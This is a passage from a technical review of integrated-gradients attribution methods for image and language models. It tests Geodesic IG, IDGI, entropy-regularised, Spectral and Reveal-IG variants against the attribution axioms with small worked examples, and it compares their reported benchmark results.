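L = ∫₀¹ |dF(γ(t))/dt| dt.

This is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path. The method, called Geodesic IG, needs no VAE and explains the original classifier. But like Guided IG, it loses linearity because its path depends on the model.

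The length formula does not determine a unique path, because every path on which the output never reverses direction has the minimum length, |F(x) − F(x')|. For x₁x₂, the straight line, both routes along the edges and the curve x₂ = x₁² all have length 1. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the model is flat, but the problem is more general, since moving along a contour of the output adds no length even where the model is not flat.

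They justify the method by a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute attributions to add up to |F(x) − F(x')|. Their theorem states that a path satisfies it if and only if the path is a geodesic. The linear model F = 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every path gives the attributions (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic here because the output rises steadily along it. The same attributions also follow from linearity, dummy and completeness without any path, so no method can satisfy those three axioms and the new one. A feature that lowers the score should get a negative attribution, and the new axiom forbids this whenever another feature raises the score.

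In practice, Salek and Enguehard compute something else. For models with few features, they connect each of several thousand sample points to its nearest neighbours and give each connection a cost, its length times the average size of the gradient along it. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the cheapest route. This cost penalises steep regions whichever way the path crosses them, so it does favour particular paths. For images, they start from the straight line and push its points away from steep regions, with a penalty for straying too far. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, which would pull the points towards steep regions.)

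Salek and Enguehard masked the highest-ranked pixels in 100 photographs and measured the average fall in the label's probability. It fell by 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for both integrated gradients and gradient times input, and 0.16 for a random ranking, but they give no margins of error. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per explanation, compared with about a second for integrated gradients. In one picture, it highlighted black jets that integrated gradients with a black baseline had missed. A curved path can give black pixels attribution because they may brighten along the way and darken again.

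### Between two words

For text, the straight line runs between embeddings. Most points on it, such as half the embedding of "cat", correspond to no word, and a language model trained on text never receives them as input. With images, by contrast, halving the brightness of a photograph gives a dimmer photograph.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through other words, and reports better results than integrated gradients on several language models. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the sentences along this path can mean something different from the original. It moves one word at a time, starting from the "mask" token, and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The mask token is a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during training.

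When only one word moves at a time, completeness means that the attributions of the numbers in its embedding add up to the output for the whole sentence minus the output with that word masked. Before any rescaling, the word's score is therefore the same as its occlusion score, which takes two runs of the model and no gradients. Any path from the mask to the word gives the same score, so it doesn't matter that the points in between are meaningless. The disadvantage, as always with occlusion, is that an interaction between words is counted once for every word in it.

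Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, return to a path that stays close to actual words. They tested it on sentiment classification and question answering using three metrics, and report that it outperformed existing methods on almost all of them.

These gains may not carry over to current language models. Most generate text from left to right and have no mask token, which *Sequential Integrated Gradients* recommends as the baseline only where it is available. The method also needs many gradients for long prompts. With 50 steps per word, a 1,000-word prompt needs 50,000, while occlusion gives the same word scores with 1,001 runs of the model.

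### Dividing each step by squared gradients

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path but change how each step's credit is divided. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, can be added to integrated gradients, Blur IG or Guided IG. They treat the part of each step that moves along a contour as noise, because it does not affect the output. They replace each step with one in the direction of the gradient that changes the output by the same amount.

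*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives a general formula that makes the methods easy to compare:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ · ΔFₖ.

Here ΔFₖ is the change in output over step k, and wᵢ is feature i's share of it. The shares add up to 1 at every step. If gᵢ is the partial derivative at that step, the methods differ only in the shares:

- Integrated gradients: wᵢ is proportional to gᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), and can be negative. (The paper leaves out the second factor and calls its version approximate.)
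- IDGI: wᵢ is proportional to gᵢ².
- The entropy-regularised method: wᵢ is proportional to e^(gᵢ²/τ), where the user chooses τ. A large τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a small one gives almost everything to the feature with the steepest slope.

The table shows the attributions for three linear models with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The last column uses τ = 3, the paper's recommended value.

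| Model | Integrated gradients | IDGI | Entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.58, 0.42) |
| −x₂ | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.42, −0.58) |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.73, 0.27) |

Linearity fails for both new methods, since the first two rows do not add up to the third. In the third row, x₂ gets positive credit although it lowers the output. Squaring removes the sign of the derivative, so every feature's credit has the sign of the step, and if the output never falls along the path, no feature can get negative credit. The entropy-regularised method also violates the dummy axiom, because it gives 0.42 to a feature that the model 2x₁ does not use.

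IDGI also violates affine scale invariance. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), it gives (1, 1). Measuring x₂ in units half as large halves its partial derivative, and the attributions become (1.6, 0.4). A feature can also get credit when its value doesn't change. If the baseline for the same model is (0, 1), only x₁ changes, but IDGI gives each feature 0.5. Sensitivity is no longer guaranteed either, because the output may rise where x₁ gets a small share of the credit and fall where it gets a large one, so that its total credit cancels out.

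These methods satisfy implementation invariance and completeness. Completeness holds for any number of steps, provided that the shares are defined, because the changes ΔFₖ always add up to F(x) − F(x'). The completeness gap is therefore useless as a check on these methods. *Strengthening Interpretability* shows that IDGI nevertheless depends more on the number of steps than the methods it modifies, because the replacement move changes the output by the right amount only if it is short.

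The entropy-regularisation paper reports large gains in stability. On one network, small changes to the image changed the attributions about 116 times less than with IDGI, the next best method. Much of this gain may come from the size of the attributions. When a method spreads a score almost evenly over more than 100,000 numbers, each number is tiny and so is any change in it. On a measure of relative change, the method beat the next best by a factor of between 1.4 and 13. A map with perfectly equal shares would be even more stable in this sense, but would contain no information about individual pixels.

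### Large patterns first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* changes the order in which the parts of an image appear. It treats the difference between image and baseline as a table of numbers, one table per colour, and splits it by singular value decomposition:

x − x' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term is a pattern made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, and σ is its strength. The first k terms give the closest approximation with k patterns. In photographs, the strong patterns are usually broad shapes, and the weak ones are usually fine texture and noise.

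Pattern i begins to appear at t = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁) and is complete once t has increased by ω. With the paper's setting of ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern appears between t = 0 and t = 0.4, and a pattern half as strong appears between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7. With ω = 1, all patterns grow together and the path is a straight line.

A four-pixel image shows how this affects the axioms. Let the top row be (1, 1) and the bottom row (1, 0), with a black baseline. After the first pattern alone, the rows are (1.17, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.45). The top left pixel is now too bright and the black pixel is grey, so both must darken again. The path is therefore not monotone, and non-decreasing positivity is not guaranteed. If a model multiplies the two top pixels and the patterns appear strictly one after the other, the attributions are (0.28, 0.72), although both pixels are white and play the same role. Symmetry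 preservation fails, as it does for Blur IG. The paper proves a different kind of symmetry, in which the attribution map rotates or flips with the image if rotating or mirroring the image never changes the model's output. Linearity, dummy and completeness hold because the path depends only on the input and the baseline.

The method takes about 16 per cent longer than integrated gradients. The main measure of performance is the insertion score minus the deletion score. On this measure, the method was the best of ten in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet photographs it scored between 0.34 and 0.38, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 for Blur IG and 0.16 to 0.24 for integrated gradients. In a small trial on text, it approached the results of integrated gradients only when ω was large, so ordering the patterns did not help there.

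### From a vague input to a precise one

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, move through probability distributions instead of images. At each point on their path, every pixel i is random, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the method, Reveal-IG, follows the expected output G. The path begins with μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, where 0 is the average colour, and ends with μᵢ = xᵢ and σᵢ = 0.25. A pixel's attribution has one part from its mean and one from its uncertainty:

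Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ (∂G/∂μᵢ)(dμᵢ/dt) + (∂G/∂ log σᵢ²)(d log σᵢ²/dt) ] dt.

The attributions add up to the change in the expected output, which can differ a lot from F(x) − F(x'). For F(x) = x², the expected output is μ² + σ². At the input 1, it rises from 1 to 1.0625 along the path, so the only feature gets an attribution of 0.0625. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it an attribution of 1. The smaller value is correct for the new comparison because a typical input already has an average output of 1. Linearity and dummy hold if σ ends at the same value for every model, but Murphy and Shrestha also describe a version that adapts the final σ to the model, which breaks linearity.

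Averaging weakens the influence of distant inputs that lie on the line. In one test, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a function of two features around a circle, far from the input. Integrated gradients' attributions changed sharply when the bump crossed the line, while Reveal-IG's changed less. But the random images are as unrealistic as baselines of random noise. For tabular data, the method draws each feature from values in the training set and needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models without gradients.

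Reveal-IG came first or second on every reported score in tests on 1,000 photographs and two networks. It led most clearly on scores that use the signs of the attributions, which the squared-gradient methods largely discard.

### Can the gains be compared?

The reported gains come from different tests. The table lists the main experiments on photographs.

| Method | Images | Networks | Main scores |
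|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold IG | Pets, flowers | VGG-16, ResNet-18, Inception v1 | Infidelity, stability under attack |
| Geodesic IG | 100 from Pascal VOC | ConvNext | Fall in probability after masking |
| Entropy-regularised | ImageNet, pets | Eleven, old and new | Insertion, deletion, outlines, stability |
| Spectral IG | ImageNet, pets, flowers | VGG-16, ResNet-18, Inception v3 | Insertion minus deletion, retraining |
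| Reveal-IG | 1,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | Insertion minus deletion, signed effects, outlines |

Most of these tests use a black baseline for integrated gradients, but the Reveal-IG paper uses the average colour. Results can conflict even when two papers use a score with the same name. On ImageNet, Guided IG had a worse deletion score than integrated gradients on all six networks in the entropy-regularised paper, but a better one on all three networks in the Spectral IG paper. Both papers used black baselines and 200 steps, but they tested different networks and may also have filled in the deleted pixels differently.

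IDGI has the best support from outside its own group. *Strengthening Interpretability* repeated the experiments on ten networks with about 35,000 images each, and its results mostly matched the original claims, with exceptions on some networks. The entropy-regularised paper, which proposes a competing method, also found that IDGI beat integrated gradients on insertion and deletion on all six ImageNet networks, but that IDGI's maps matched object outlines less well on those networks. Squaring probably concentrates the map on so few pixels that most of the object falls below the highlighting threshold.

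Manifold IG did less well when a competing group tested it. In the Spectral IG paper, it scored below integrated gradients in seven of nine combinations, mostly by small margins, though these tests used a different score from the original evaluation. Salek and Enguehard chose not to compare Geodesic IG with Manifold IG because they would have had to reproduce both experimental set-ups in full.

Insertion and deletion also cannot detect most of the violated axioms, because they depend only on the ranking of the pixels. A method that gives a little positive credit to every pixel the network ignores can still rank those pixels last. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting the baseline, the path and the other assumptions behind each attribution. The checklist would make conflicting results easier to trace, but a fair comparison would still require running the methods on the same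 networks and evaluating them with the same metrics.
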